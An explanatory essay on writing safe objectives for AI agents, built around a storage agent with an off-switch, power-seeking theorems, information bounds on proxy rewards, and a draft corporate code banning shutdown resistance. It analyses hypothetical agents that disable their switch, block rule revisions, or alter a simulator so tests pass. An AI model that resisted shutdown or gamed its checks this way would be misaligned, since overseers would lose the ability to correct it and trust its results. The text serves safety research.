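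A rule about the agent's own actions is also easier to satisfy. We can delete the forbidden moves from the game graph, and as long as the agent has another move in every state, no environment can make it break the rule. Both rules are safety properties, but checking the rule about actions requires the state to record who disabled the switch.

Under the narrower rule, the agent could still install an update that lets another program disable the switch. A designer could prevent this by forbidding the agent to cause anything that would not have happened if it had done nothing. That test would not protect the disk, however. If the environment keeps adding data, the disk overflows when the agent does nothing, so an agent that let it overflow would pass the test. The storage agent therefore needs a rule about outcomes for the disk and a rule about actions for the switch.

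### Certain safety or the best chance of it

If the agent starts in a safe region, it can meet the objective "never lose" by staying there. It may need to take some control to do so, for example by disabling the switch, but once it is certain never to lose, more control does not help it meet the objective. If no safe region exists, a designer may instead ask the agent to maximise the probability of never losing. The agent then benefits from any extra control that raises this probability.

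The unreliable storage agent from the section on chance failures loses with probability 1% in each round, and after each successful round there is a 2% chance that the operator installs an archiver that never fails. Suppose that after each successful round there is also a 3% chance that the operator switches the agent off instead, and that the operator stops using the switch once the new archiver is in place. The agent can disable the switch. It can also take over the ordering of equipment, which raises the chance of getting the new archiver from 2% to 10% per successful round.

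| What the agent does | Chance of never losing if off is a loss | Chance of never losing if off is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 33% | 83% |
| Disables the switch | 66% | 66% |
| Takes over ordering | 71% | 93% |
| Does both | 91% | 91% |

If being off counts as a loss, the agent does best by disabling the switch and taking over the ordering. If being off counts as safe, it does best by leaving the switch alone, since being switched off protects it from a later overflow, but it still gains by taking over the ordering. Counting shutdown as safe therefore removes the agent's motive to resist shutdown, but not its motive to control other things that affect its risk of losing.

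With no prospect of a new archiver, this agent will almost surely lose if it is never switched off. If being off also counts as a loss, every policy has a 0% chance of never losing, so the objective gives no preference between them. If the designer then asks for the longest expected run, the agent again has a motive to disable the switch, because it lasts 100 rounds on average with the switch disabled and about 25 with it working.

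Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. These symmetries occur in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. For example, suppose an agent can either be off forever or stay on and settle permanently in any one of nine other states. If we assign ten different rewards to these ten states at random, off has the highest reward one time in ten, so an agent that maximises its reward stays on in the other 90% of cases.

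An objective that only divides states into bad and safe ones can give a different result. If we mark one of the ten states as bad at random, there is a 10% chance that it is the off state and the agent must stay on. Otherwise, being off is as good as any other safe state. If we mark nine states at random, the chance that the agent must stay on rises to 90%. As long as at least one state is safe, this chance equals the share of states that are bad. A short list of bad states therefore gives the agent little reason to resist shutdown, provided that being off isn't on the list and doesn't lead to a state that is.

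Designers also don't choose objectives at random, so a result about most reward functions doesn't show what a particular one rewards. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) finds that even randomly chosen desires favour choices that leave less to chance and allow more choices later, but he argues that these tendencies only weakly support predictions of catastrophe. The 2021 theorem is also limited to optimal policies. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimise an objective while it runs. They leave open when such a system is safe.

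### How much information a safe objective needs

The off-switch games have so few states that we could list the bad ones. Marklund and colleagues study the case where there is a vast number of possible outcomes. In their model, a designer has a true reward function R, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. R is too complex to write down, so the agent gets a proxy, R̂, and chooses a policy that maximises it.

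Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of agent that don't know the true reward, R. The first behaves randomly and doesn't know the environment either. A humanoid robot of this kind falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Let V₀ be the best average true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve. The second agent is highly capable but maximises an objective unrelated to R, so it may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Let V̄ be the best average true reward that such an agent can achieve, and σ̄ the standard deviation of this reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is well below V₀. They choose a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and call any performance below it catastrophic.

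Their main theorem has four important conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so information about one outcome reveals nothing about another.
- R reveals nothing about which outcomes the agent can bring about.

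Under these conditions, if the agent's average true reward is at least V†, then

I(R; R̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I(R; R̂) is the amount of information that the proxy contains about the true reward, in bits. A designer who writes the proxy in a message of fixed length needs at least this many bits. To find p, take the best chance an informed agent has of producing a given outcome, average it over the possible environments, and choose the outcome for which this average is highest. The other factor is

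D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)),

which measures how much better than chance the proxy has to be.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. In a simplified version of the proof, we sort the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The proxy therefore has to rank a good outcome first in nearly every group.

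Suppose each outcome is worth 1 or 0, and one in a thousand is worth 1. The bound then holds with V̄ = 0.001 in place of V̄ + σ̄/2. With V† = 0.5, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A computer can store that much, though it would be a lot to write by hand.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They estimate that specifying one complete outcome for a coding agent, including all the prompts, data and logs it will ever see, might take terabytes, and that the designer may need millions or billions of such outcomes. But by their own analysis, the designer needs only enough information to pick out *some* safe outcome, and that amount depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough, however long each history is. The designer needs a terabyte only if safe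 outcomes are as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. That could be true if trillions of details all had to be right independently, but the theorem does not prove it.

### Whether a prohibition escapes the bound

A prohibition on outcomes can itself be a proxy that assigns 0 to every outcome on a list of bad ones and 1 to the rest. Many outcomes then tie for the highest value. In the model, the agent breaks ties by a fixed order unrelated to what the designer wants, so safety depends almost entirely on the list. If only one outcome in a thousand is safe and at least half of the unlisted outcomes must be safe, the designer must list at least 99.8% of all outcomes, which is about 99.9% of the bad ones.

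A single rule can cover many outcomes, so no one would write such a list item by item. Marklund and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, which divides the outcomes into *cells*, groups of outcomes with the same true reward. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching a cell instead of a single outcome. They argue that this grouping is unlikely to help, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable, p doesn't change at all.

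For the original storage agent, p is much larger for the cell "no overflow" than for an exact history. If each delivery is 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of deliveries over 20 rounds. The agent can't choose which one occurs, so any exact history is very unlikely. But it can keep the level at 3 or below in all of them, so it reaches the cell with probability 1, and the bound shrinks to the few bits of D.

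Everything in that cell still has to be acceptable, and for a highly capable agent some of it may not be. The agent could prevent every overflow by deleting new data or disabling the customers' computers. A short rule about outcomes avoids the large bound only if everything it permits is good enough or the agent doesn't search hard among what it permits.

Rules about actions avoid this problem more easily, because the theorem covers only objectives that evaluate outcomes. An agent that follows the rule "do nothing" contains no information about R, yet it achieves about V₀ in the situations that Marklund and colleagues have in mind. But a rule about actions can't specify a result that nobody knows how to produce, such as a cure for cancer, and being able to specify such results is the main attraction of consequentialist objectives.

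Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with little information can do better than V₀ if it optimises less. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. For any positive number of bits, some combination of proxy and penalty strength beats V₀, as long as those policies sometimes differ in true value. In practice, developers get a similar effect by keeping a model close to its original version or by stopping training early.

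Marklund and colleagues give an example of a catastrophe that resembles the first off-switch game. A coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its objective counts outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A designer could patch this objective by not counting protective shutdowns, and Marklund and colleagues agree that one can usually rule out a particular failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many to identify in advance.

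### When the list goes out of date

Even a complete list of losing states may not stay complete. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of values is enough to keep a highly autonomous system aligned, because three problems combine: data about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose, human values conflict in ways that no single ranking can settle, and an AI system changes the world for which its values were written.

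The last problem matters most for a list of bad states. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that must get consent, defined as explicit approval, before it takes important actions. Over time, users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant never enters the state "acted without approval", but approval no longer protects the users' independence as it once did.

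Conflicting values seem to be less of a problem for prohibitions. People who rank liberty and equality differently can still agree that a storage system must not lose their data. The problem returns when two prohibitions can't both hold, as with the robot on the narrow bridge.

Spizzirri thinks written rules become a problem only when they stop changing in response to the activity they govern, and he accepts that fixed rules are often adequate for tools with a limited task and outside supervision. The storage agent is such a tool as long as its disk and customers stay much the same.

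Allowing revisions creates another version of the off-switch problem. Suppose the operator can install a larger disk and change the limit from 3 units to 10. If the original list of losing states stays in force, a level of 4 still counts as a loss after the change. An agent that will follow the new limit could then lose under the original list, so it has a reason to block the revision. The designer can avoid this by making the current list part of the state and judging each moment by the list in force at the time. The agent may then benefit from getting the list shortened, so changing the list without authority must also count as losing.

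Some catastrophes are easier to specify because they have a reliable sign. A wallet's balance shows whether it is empty, and a disk's usage shows whether it has run out of space. The sign can be approximate. A designer can accept a rule that forbids some harmless actions if it blocks every harmful one and leaves the agent enough to do. For example, a low limit on daily transfers would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's gift, whatever the agent believed about its balance.

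This reply is convincing for harms that must pass through something measurable. It fails if the agent can alter the measurement, as the coding agent did with the simulator, so a meter the agent can't write to is better than a report it produces. Nobody has such a meter for manipulated consent.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

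The ban on resisting shutdown is a rule about the model's own actions, like the rule that the storage agent must not disable its switch. It gives the model no reason to guard the switch against other people. If the ban has no exceptions, it also settles the case where no safe strategy existed because disabling the switch and an overflow after a press both counted as losing. The agent must leave the switch alone, even though the disk may overflow after a press.

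The ban on hidden reasoning is harder to check. Spizzirri points out that an explanation can be clear and convincing without reflecting how the system reached its answer. Someone who reads only the explanation can't tell whether the model has already broken the rule.

"Resisting" also needs a definition, because an agent can make shutdown risky without touching the switch. With a disk of capacity 10, the normal storage agent can safely leave up to 8 units at the end of each turn. If the operator then switches the agent off, the disk can overflow on the second delivery, so the operator may not dare to do it. If the agent empties the disk each turn, an overflow takes at least six deliveries. A designer who wants the disk to hold four deliveries after shutdown can require the agent never to leave more than 2 units. This is another safety property, and the normal agent can satisfy it forever.
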